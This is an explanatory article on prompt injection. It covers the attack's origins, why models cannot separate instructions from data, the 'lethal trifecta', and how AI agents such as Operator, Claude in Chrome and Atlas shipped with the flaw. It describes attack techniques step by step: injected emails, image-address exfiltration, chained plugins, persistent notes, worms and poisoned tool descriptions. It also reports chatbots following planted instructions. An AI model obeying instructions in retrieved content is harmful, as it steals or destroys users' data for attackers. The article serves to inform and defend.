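# Prompt injection: how AI agents shipped with a known, unsolved security flaw

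## What is prompt injection, and why is it hard to stop?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker puts instructions in material the model is only supposed to process, such as a document to translate or an email to summarize, and the model follows them. If the software only displays the model's answer, the result may be no worse than a bad translation. The attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it is connected to tools such as a mailbox or a web browser and chooses and carries out a series of actions for a user.

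The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted examples online. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the translation task and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. He then wrote a longer prompt warning that the passage might contain trick instructions and telling the model to disregard them, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again. The warning had no special authority because it reached the model in the same form as the trick.

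### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The model receives a chat as a single sequence, even though the product displays it as a conversation between separate parties.

OpenAI has published the exact message format for its gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool (whatever a connected tool sends back). Software joins the messages end to end and adds special tokens to mark where each one begins and which role it has. The documentation also ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority for when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

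Although this ranking resembles the permission system of an ordinary computer, it exists only as a tendency the model learned in training. An operating system refuses when a program tries to open a file it has no right to open, whatever the program contains. No such barrier separates the messages in a token sequence, and a sentence from a web page enters the same calculation as a sentence from the developer.

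In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the strength of that tendency in four openly available models. They wrapped identical passages in the markers of each role and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which role's markers surrounded the text. Then they relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the markers determined how the models registered the text, the classifier should have reported "tool". Instead it gave the "user" role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" no more than 20 per cent, which showed that the models registered text that sounded like a user as user text, regardless of its label.

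The same confusion predicted real failures. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a secret file, and varied only the wording around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most. The four models tested were mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), so larger commercial systems may separate the roles better. In a related test, plain, familiar injections succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. A less familiar form of the same attack raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent, which fits the paper's reading that the models had learned to recognise known attacks but not to track who was speaking.

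### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose Anna uses an assistant that can search, read and send her mail, and she asks it to summarize her unread messages. This invented example resembles one about an imaginary assistant called Marvin in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025). The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that it writes and ordinary software executes.

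| Step | What the software adds to the sequence | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instructions, a description of each mail tool, and Anna's request | A tool call to fetch the unread messages |
| 2 | Five messages, labelled as tool output. Four are ordinary. The fifth comes from a stranger, and a passage in it addresses the assistant, claims Anna's approval and asks for her password-reset emails | A tool call to search the mailbox for password-reset emails |
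| 3 | The search results: two emails with reset links | A tool call to send both emails to the stranger |
| 4 | A confirmation that the mail has gone out | A summary of the unread messages, for Anna to read |

The outcome depends on step 2, where the sequence holds Anna's request and the stranger's, and the model calculates a continuation from both. It may well produce the summary, in which case nothing bad happens. The output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once can succeed on the next try.

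If the model does produce the search request, the software has no basis for refusing it. In OpenAI's format, a tool call names a tool and supplies the data for it but doesn't record which passage in the sequence led to the call, so a search Anna asked for looks the same as one the stranger asked for. The software also sends the whole sequence back to the model after each tool result, so the stranger's passage is still there at step 3, when the model writes the request to send. The stranger needed only Anna's address for this, and every component worked as its makers intended.

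### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack on Anna is an indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for attacks in which a third party plants instructions in content that a model will later retrieve. An attacker can put the text on a web page, in lettering that human visitors cannot see, and wait for a search to find it, or can email it to the victim.

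In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. Goodside's translation trick was direct, and so were the attacks on a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released in September 2022 to reply to posts about remote work. People soon got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president. Attacks like these harm the developer by making its product look foolish in public. Indirect injection usually harms the user, who has done nothing wrong and may never learn what happened.

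Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get around the rules a model's maker trained into it, for instance to obtain a recipe for napalm. It requires neither a third party nor an application with its own instructions to override. Willison (2024) devoted a post to the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explained that developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking often dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and not a problem they need to deal with.

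Usage is still inconsistent. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, the OWASP list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A product that promises protection against "prompt injection" may therefore have been built mainly to stop jailbreaks, and its reported success rate may be a poor guide to how well it would stop an email like the one Anna received.

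### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a flaw that has troubled websites for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website builds a query by joining a fixed piece of SQL, the username a visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark into one string. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the username early, and the database treats whatever follows as SQL. In Willison's example, what follows is a command to delete the table of users.

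The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the fixed part with a placeholder in it,

`select * from users where username = ?`

and hands over the username separately. Whatever the visitor types can now only fill the place of the question mark. A username made of SQL commands is just an odd username that matches nobody.

In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already accepted the two separately, but injections in the data field still worked on it. Goodside tried quoting the untrusted text in a strict data format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that got through. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post saying that a parameterised prompt was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with models as they were then built.

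Quotation works in SQL because its formal grammar defines exactly where a piece of text ends, and the database software always applies that grammar. English has no mark that turns a command into mere data. "Please send the invoice to accounts" is a request when Anna types it to her assistant, but information when it appears in an email she wants summarised. If that email is Maria's latest and Anna tells the assistant to do whatever Maria asked for in it, the sentence becomes a request again. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text could not do that last task.

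In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, accepted that both flaws let an attacker's data act as an instruction, but argued that they can't be fixed the same way. A database stores data and executes instructions as separate operations, so a fix such as the parameterised query can enforce the difference. In a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and labels that mark the data are all attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. Somebody who thinks of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will look for an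 equivalent fix, and may believe a vendor who claims to sell one.

The NCSC was partly correcting itself. Two years earlier, it had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C still finds part of the history of SQL injection instructive. Attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the flaw, and better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

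The next-token argument is sound, but it shows only that a language model's design doesn't guarantee resistance to injection. A model might still resist it well. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, calls the problem unsolvable in one place but elsewhere concedes that nobody knows how much of it is inherent and how much comes from the way developers train the models. The second statement seems safer. Even a low failure rate may be too high, though. Willison calls 99 per cent protection "a failing grade" in application security because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

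### A confused deputy

David C would rather class prompt injection with another old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. The phrase comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave it the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy wrote that the compiler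 "serves two masters." It drew some of its authority from Tymshare and some from the customer, and had no way to indicate which it was using.

His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have.

Anna's assistant is in the compiler's position. It has her authority over the mailbox, but the stranger, who has none, supplies the words that direct it. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. His compiler wrote its statistics at one known place in its code and the debugging output at another, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A model produces all its tool calls through the same calculation over the same sequence. This is why David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable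 deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage, mainly through ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not search Anna's mailbox.

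### Three conditions for data theft

The "lethal trifecta" in the title of Willison's essay is a combination of three conditions which together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user or the developer could have written;
- it has some way to send data to a place the attacker can read, which security specialists call exfiltration.

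An email account meets all three conditions because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. In other products, the way data can leave is harder to spot. If a chat window displays images, for example, a model can produce a link to an image on the attacker's server with the stolen data written into the address. The window then sends the data to the attacker as soon as it tries to load the image.

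Removing any one condition prevents the theft, and Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove. In the many cases he has collected, vendors usually responded by blocking it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, accepted links only to approved addresses, but a researcher found an approved Microsoft address that forwarded requests to any other site. Blocking every route is even harder when users combine tools from different suppliers, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. One tool may provide access to private data and another a way to send it out, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

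Willison points out that the three conditions apply only to data theft. If Anna's assistant can delete mail, a stranger's message could get it to empty her inbox without sending any data out. Some attacks do not even require the model to have a tool. David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. The candidate gets the interview even though no data leaves the system.

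## What was known by the end of 2023?

The earliest documented warning reached OpenAI on 3 May 2022, in an email from Preamble, an AI security company. Preamble had given GPT-3 text to classify and found that instructions inside the text could override the task. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. A reply that quick can hardly reflect an assessment, so it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI thought the problem was serious.

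Preamble followed the common computer security practice of telling the maker about a flaw privately, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. Preamble published its report on 22 September 2022, eleven days after Riley Goodside posted his translation examples. By then developers were already paying to build software on GPT-3.

### The public warnings of September 2022

Simon Willison wrote the post that named prompt injection for developers building on language models. He pointed out that an attacker could also get a model to print the developer's instructions, which a company might want to keep from competitors. Some people suggested using a language model to check for attacks. Willison shared a counterexample from Marco Buono in which the suspicious text also told the checker to report that nothing was wrong, and it did.

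Users goaded a Twitter bot belonging to a service called Remoteli.io into threatening the president. They also got it to reveal its instructions and to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer. They didn't need to know how to program, because they could copy an attack that had worked and change a few words.

The day after the bot's release, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" He rejected protection that worked only 99 per cent of the time because, however many tests a developer ran, some untested sentence might still get through. Even a developer who found safe wording would have to start again with each new model, which might interpret it differently.

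He still hoped for separate fields for instructions and data, but wanted formal research showing that the separation held. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, accepted the developer's instructions in a separate system message. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, reported getting past it by typing text formatted to look like a new system message.

### Two early attempts at a defence

Three researchers at New York University tried to train such a separation into GPT-3 in 2022, though they posted the study only in 2025 (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*). They put markers around everything the user typed, then trained the models further on examples in which the correct answer ignored any instruction between the markers. This training reduced the success rate of attempts to replace the model's task to zero, from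 26 per cent on Ada, 31 per cent on Babbage and 18 per cent on Curie, all smaller versions of GPT-3.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. The attacks came from an existing open-source test kit, and the study reports no attempt to adapt them to beat the new training. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, cost too much to retrain, so the researchers never tested the defence on the kind of model that Preamble had reported as vulnerable. They also concluded that larger models were more vulnerable, but their figures only partly support this. Of the task-replacement attacks, 24 per cent worked on Davinci, slightly fewer than on the much smaller Ada. Sandoval and colleagues now call their 2022 belief that such training could fix the flaw "overly optimistic".

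In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credited Jon Cefalu with the May report to OpenAI and advised companies that had not yet adopted models steered by prompts to wait for a secure one. He advised companies already using them to combine several protections, such as limiting the length and characters of the input and checking the format of the output. He also proposed a test in which the software asks the model to repeat a random code and attaches the user's text. If the model returns anything but the code, the user's text has hijacked it, and the software rejects that text.

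Selvi conceded that an attack might do nothing in the trial and still work in the real run, but he thought that all the layers together could make a harmful attack "nearly impossible". That may be fair for a form that accepts a phone number, where software can reject everything except digits. It's much less convincing for an assistant that reads web pages, because a page can be long and contain almost anything.

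### Greshake and colleagues describe the third-party attack

Most of this early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection. By May, the researchers had expanded the paper with tests on commercial products.

Besides web pages and email, Greshake and colleagues considered tricking a user into pasting the attacker's text. The planted text could be tiny, because it could direct the model to fetch a longer injection from elsewhere. The researchers compared reading untrusted text to running an untrusted program, since a model may act on whatever it reads. Malicious programs can steal data, copy themselves to other machines, survive a restart and take orders from a distant server, and the researchers built a language-model version of each of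 these attacks.

For these tests, the researchers wrote their own chat application, first on GPT-3 and later on GPT-4, with tools for searching, reading pages, handling email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and couldn't reach any real system. In the email test, the assistant read a message containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the same message. If the recipients also had assistants reading their mail, the injection could keep spreading as a worm.

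The researchers used stored notes to test whether an attack could persist after a reset. An injection led the assistant to save part of the attack in its notes. After the reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes from the last conversation, and the attack then took effect again. In the remote-control test, the assistant fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server before answering each request. The researchers had designed the application before Bing Chat or ChatGPT's plugins existed, as a guess at future products. By May they found that it closely matched what companies were releasing.

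A version of Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, ran in the Edge browser's sidebar and could read the page the user had open. Greshake told Motherboard that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began. An injection on the page could therefore reach Bing even if the user never asked about the page. In one test, the researchers played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. After learning that the user was a journalist, it asked about a pen name or real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link whose address contained the name in scrambled form. The injection had specified the goal but none of the questions Bing asked.

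Willison (2023) linked to Greshake's demonstration on 1 March and called letting chatbots read arbitrary untrusted text "a huge recipe for trouble". According to Greshake, whose demonstration page was on GitHub's hosting service, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from reading pages there. That block would not have affected the same text on another site.

Other injections got Bing Chat to promise a free gift card as bait for the user's login details, to offer links of the kind that spread malware, and to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. One made it avoid *The New York Times* as a source. When the researchers asked why, it searched for articles to discredit the newspaper. Another gave it a time-consuming background task, and it often timed out without answering. Microsoft's filter ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but prompts it would normally stop in the chat box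 got through when they were in a web page.

Greshake and colleagues didn't measure how often their attacks worked, so the size of the risk remained unclear. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, became much less effective inside larger programs. They couldn't test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins because they had no access to them. But the injections often worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attack required.

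They also explained why a filter might not help. A simple filter that had never learned to follow instructions would be hard to hijack, but it might miss an encoded injection like the one Bing Chat had decoded and followed. A filter that could decode the injection might be open to the same attack. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, and wrote that the "fast-paced rollout of LLM-integrated applications demands we swiftly address the problem".

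### OpenAI gives ChatGPT plugins

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI began releasing plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Expedia for travel and Zapier for working with other applications, including email. Before the release, red teamers attacked the plugins to find weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that they had found ways for plugins released without safeguards to perform "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received.

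OpenAI knew of the danger when it launched the plugins, and it told the public. It released them gradually, starting with a small group of users and developers. Its own browsing plugin could request pages but not submit forms. OpenAI acknowledged that this limit reduced some risks without eliminating them. One remaining risk was that a page request, like an image request, can carry data out in the web address.

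Three weeks later, Willison described how a stranger could attack an email assistant that a developer had recently demonstrated. The attacker could send a message with instructions to forward the most interesting recent emails and then delete the evidence. In another example, an email read through one ChatGPT plugin could contain instructions to query a customer database through a second plugin and put the results in a link. Clicking the link would send the data to the attacker. Willison advised developers to show users each email before sending it, but warned that people could still be tricked into clicking such a link. Later that month, he proposed a design meant to limit the damage.

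The theft that soon followed needed no click. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated it on 19 May 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement. He gave the steps on his blog, in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page, and a plugin called WebPilot fetches it.
2. Instructions in the page direct ChatGPT to the user's email, which it can read through the Zapier plugin.
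3. ChatGPT summarises the latest message and adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. WebPilot loads that address, and the server receives the summary.

ChatGPT sometimes asked users to confirm a step, so Rehberger's page also told it not to ask. Zapier responded by requiring a confirmation outside the model's control. Rehberger explained that an ordinary link in the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker could tell ChatGPT to click it. He added that the attacker didn't have to own the web page and only needed to control some of its text, such as a comment.

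In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins he had seen. Thacker (2023) said such attacks had mostly been theoretical until then. It was still a researcher's demonstration, and injections were unreliable. Tom's Hardware said in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* that a bot might follow an injected instruction half the time or less, and ChatGPT recognised and refused one attack the reporter tried.

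### Slow repairs

The attack that the reporter tried leaks data through the address of an image. Roman Samoilenko had found this flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March. Willison (2023) explained Samoilenko's method in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. A website secretly added instructions to any text a visitor copied, so that the visitor would paste them into ChatGPT. Rehberger found the image flaw independently and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. In an earlier post, also called *ChatGPT Plugins*, he wrote that OpenAI considered displaying such images a feature and planned no change, even after he pointed out that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely.

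OpenAI began to address the problem in December, more than eight months after his report, by making ChatGPT check whether an image address was safe before loading it. The iPhone app didn't yet have the check, and Willison expected attackers to find ways around it.

A plugin's developer could also put instructions in its description, which ChatGPT read as soon as a user enabled the plugin. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store and found one, a writing aid for Amazon sellers, whose description told ChatGPT always to reply in English. Once a user had enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. This was harmless, but a hostile developer could use a description to collect the user's conversation. Hiding instructions in a tool's description or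 output later became known as tool poisoning.

OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed afterwards. Iqbal and colleagues considered the review weak. OpenAI also required plugins to ask for confirmation before making requests that might alter the user's data. As worded, that rule wouldn't have covered Rehberger's attack, in which one plugin only read mail and the other only loaded pages.

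Other companies released products with the same weakness. Google's Bard chatbot gained access to users' personal documents in 2023. By early November, researchers had shown that a document shared with the user could make Bard leak data from earlier in the chat through an image address. Google let Bard load images only from Google's own domain, but it also let outsiders run small programs on that domain, and one of those programs could receive the data.

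At the end of November, researchers showed Writer.com, which sold writing software to businesses, how a web page could extract a customer's private files. Writer replied, "We do not consider this to be a security issue". The leak appeared to be fixed by 18 December, according to Willison.

### Attacks foreseen by December 2023

| Route in | Damage | Evidence by December 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
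| Text typed by a user | Public threats and false accusations; disclosure of the developer's instructions | Live Twitter bot | Willison |
| Web page open beside the chat | Theft of personal details; links to scams and malware | Tests on Bing Chat | Greshake and colleagues |
| Web page open beside the chat | False summaries, suppressed sources, failure to answer | Tests on Bing Chat | Greshake and colleagues |
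| Email read by an assistant | Private mail forwarded and deleted | Described, not tested | Willison |
| Email read by an assistant | Injection sent on to the user's contacts | Test on a mock application | Greshake and colleagues |
| The assistant's stored notes | Attack returns in a later session | Test on a mock application | Greshake and colleagues |
| Attacker's server | Continuing remote control of the assistant | Test on a mock application | Greshake and colleagues |
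| Comments in a software package | Insecure code suggestions | Test on GitHub Copilot, with unreliable results | Greshake and colleagues |
| Picture shown to a model | Altered behaviour | Some success on small models | Greshake and colleagues |
| Text copied from a website | Theft of chat contents through an image address | Demonstration on ChatGPT | Willison |
| Web page fetched by a plugin | A second plugin reads the user's mail, and a summary goes to the attacker | Demonstration on ChatGPT | Embrace The Red |
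| Description of a plugin | Control of the whole session; theft of the conversation | Harmless live example; theft described, not tested | Iqbal and colleagues |
| Shared document | Theft of earlier data through an image address | Demonstration on Google Bard | Willison |

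## Which agents shipped from 2024 on, and what did their makers say about the flaw?

ChatGPT's plugins could reach only services whose owners had built a connection for them. From late 2024, companies released agents that operated a computer through its screen, as a person does, which let them use almost any website or program. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released one in October 2024, 25 months after prompt injection got its name.

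### Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic released computer use in public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Its users were developers, who had to supply the software that sent screenshots to Claude. Claude replied with instructions to move the cursor, click or type.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes Claude's computer use as slow and often wrong. Claude scored 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70 to 75 per cent. While Anthropic was recording a coding demonstration, Claude stopped and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

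In the same post, Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern, since a screenshot of a web page could contain an attacker's instructions, and told users to take "the relevant precautions". Willison (2024) quoted fuller advice from the model card, a document describing the model and its tests. In it, Anthropic advised developers to run the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from their own), limit its access to sensitive data, restrict it to the sites it needed and keep a person involved in sensitive steps. Anthropic had also trained the model to resist injections. But it defined the attack in the card as one by "a malicious user", which describes Goodside's translation trick better than it describes a hostile web page.

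Anthropic released computer use early on purpose. It had rated the model AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale, below the levels for models that present catastrophic risks, and judged it better to face the safety problems with this model than to add the skill later to a more dangerous one. That argument is reasonable for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, but the damage from an injection depends more on what the agent can access. In October 2024 the risk was fairly low because the users were developers and the agent was not yet good enough for much serious work.

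### OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI had no comparable agent on the market at the time. A 7 January 2025 update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch. Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* gave more details from that report. An OpenAI employee told The Information that an agent in control of a computer would face more attacks and could do more damage if one succeeded. Some OpenAI staff were taken aback by what they considered Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, also criticised Anthropic and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for a similar release.

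The delay is plausible but unconfirmed. Both articles rely on The Information, and OpenAI mentioned no delay in its safety document for the launch. Bloomberg had reported in November 2024 that OpenAI executives were planning a January release, and Operator came out on 23 January. If prompt injection did delay Operator, OpenAI had probably decided on most of that delay by mid-November.

*Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025) describes Operator as a "research preview" for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* adds that only subscribers in the United States could use it at first. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, where it could order groceries, book a table or check a Gmail account.

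OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) divides the agent's risks by whether they come from the user, the model or a website. OpenAI tested the agent on 31 injection scenarios, each of which had fooled an older version. The final model was susceptible to 23 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent without protections. OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand and found only one truly concerning, which a separate monitoring program caught.

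OpenAI expected attackers to invent new injections. It said that many of its safeguards were machine-learning models and called their resistance to attack "still an open research problem". It also acknowledged that its outside testers, from twenty countries, might have missed the worst cases because they had avoided tasks that might cause real harm.

OpenAI cited that gap in testing as a reason for starting Operator with a small group. It wanted to watch how people used the agent and strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. Operator refused to make banking transactions or trade stocks, and it asked for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase. On some sites, including email services, it stopped if the user left the page.

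OpenAI was also wary of offering the underlying model to developers, who could let it control an entire computer, but it had done so by 23 May 2025. That day OpenAI (2025) announced a newer model for Operator, with the same layers of protection, and kept the developers' version on the old model.

### ChatGPT agent and the Claude pilot

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced Operator's successor on 17 July 2025. The new agent was for Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, a larger audience than Operator's. It had a visual browser like Operator's and added a text-only browser, a command line and "connectors" that could read accounts such as Gmail. Users had to log in through the agent's browser before it could take action on a connected site.

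OpenAI warned that an injection could make the new agent leak private data from a connector. It said it had strengthened Operator's safeguards, but that the new agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because it had more tools and more users. Six months earlier, OpenAI had kept Operator's release small for safety reasons, but it offered the new agent to many more people.

The agent still refused bank transfers and required supervision when it sent email. Pro subscribers could send it 400 messages a month and other paying users 40. OpenAI delayed access in the European Economic Area and Switzerland without explaining why. It advised users elsewhere to weigh the risks and turn off connectors they didn't need. The agent reached the Enterprise and Edu plans three weeks later, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

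Anthropic moved more slowly with its browser agent. In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, a post of 25 August 2025, it offered a Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The extension let Claude see the user's current page, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and advised against using the extension with legal or medical information.

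Anthropic had tested Claude with 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new protections and 11.2 per cent with them. In one attack that worked before Anthropic added the protections, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's mail without asking. Anthropic wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before it made the extension widely available.

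Anthropic had two reasons for releasing the extension at all. Internal tests could not reproduce the variety of pages people visit and requests they make, and attackers kept inventing new methods. This is a good argument for a pilot with 1,000 volunteers. Anthropic also regarded browser agents as "inevitable" and the work as urgent because other companies were already releasing them. This reason is weaker, since every company in the market could say the same about the others, and it doesn't help decide how many people should have the product or how soon.

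The pilot started with 1,000 users and lasted three months. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and attributed the decision partly to Claude's improved resistance to injection. On 18 December it added the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans, which made the extension available on every paid plan.

### Perplexity, Google and Microsoft

In the week of Operator's launch, Google announced that Gemini, its AI assistant, could carry out tasks across several phone apps. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* noted that Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a similar agent for Android phones a day later. Perplexity later built a browser called Comet. Omnius dates Comet's free release to 2 October 2025, nineteen days before OpenAI's browser came out.

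By then, Brave, which makes a competing browser, had already found that hidden text on a page could take control of Comet when a user asked for a summary, according to Nolan (2025) in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*. The attack could expose the user's emails.

In November 2024, according to The Decoder, Google was working on an agent for Chrome that would shop and book travel. By October 2025 it had built Gemini into the browser. Microsoft added automation to Copilot in 2024. Landymore pointed out that a researcher had shown that summer how an injection could make Copilot reveal a company's emails and bank transactions.

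### Atlas and an "unsolved security problem"

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Mac users worldwide could download it with a free or paid personal account. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicked and typed for the user, was available in preview on the Plus, Pro and Business plans.

Operator had worked in a separate browser on a remote server, but the Atlas agent worked in the user's everyday browser and could act in any account where the user was logged in. OpenAI encouraged new Atlas users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Its examples of tasks for the agent included ordering ingredients for a dinner party and reading through a team's old documents.

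The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. OpenAI again warned of prompt injection. It wrote that it had spent thousands of hours on test attacks, but that "our safeguards will not stop every attack".

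When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Atlas, it gave less detail about its defences than Simon Willison had expected, mostly referring readers to the system card it had written for ChatGPT agent in July. On 22 October Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained more in a long post on X, which Willison (2025) quoted and discussed in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*.

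Stuckey listed the company's precautions, including special training for the model and systems to detect attacks. He then wrote that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend "significant time and resources" trying to fool the agent. When Nolan asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to Stuckey's post.

OpenAI had made much the same admission about Operator in January, in more technical language and for a product that few people could use. Stuckey's warning was about a browser that OpenAI was offering to the general public, and it came a day after people could start importing their passwords.

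Stuckey hoped users would eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a highly competent colleague who knew about security. For the time being, he recommended the logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account. He thought the logged-in mode suited narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as filling a shopping cart, and was riskier for broad requests, such as going through someone's email and doing whatever was necessary. He compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn to use their machines responsibly.

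Willison doubted that most people ever learned to avoid viruses, and he thought it unfair to leave security decisions to them. He also questioned the comparison of an AI system to a colleague. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, but an AI system can't be held accountable in that way.

He did like the logged-out mode, and he thought OpenAI could stop new attacks quickly because it could watch for them across all its users. He was less impressed by the pause on sensitive sites. When he tried the agent on GitHub and on an online banking site, it kept going both times after he switched to another program. One person's quick trial can't establish how often the feature failed, but OpenAI had specifically said it would work on financial sites.

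### OpenAI gives up on a complete solution

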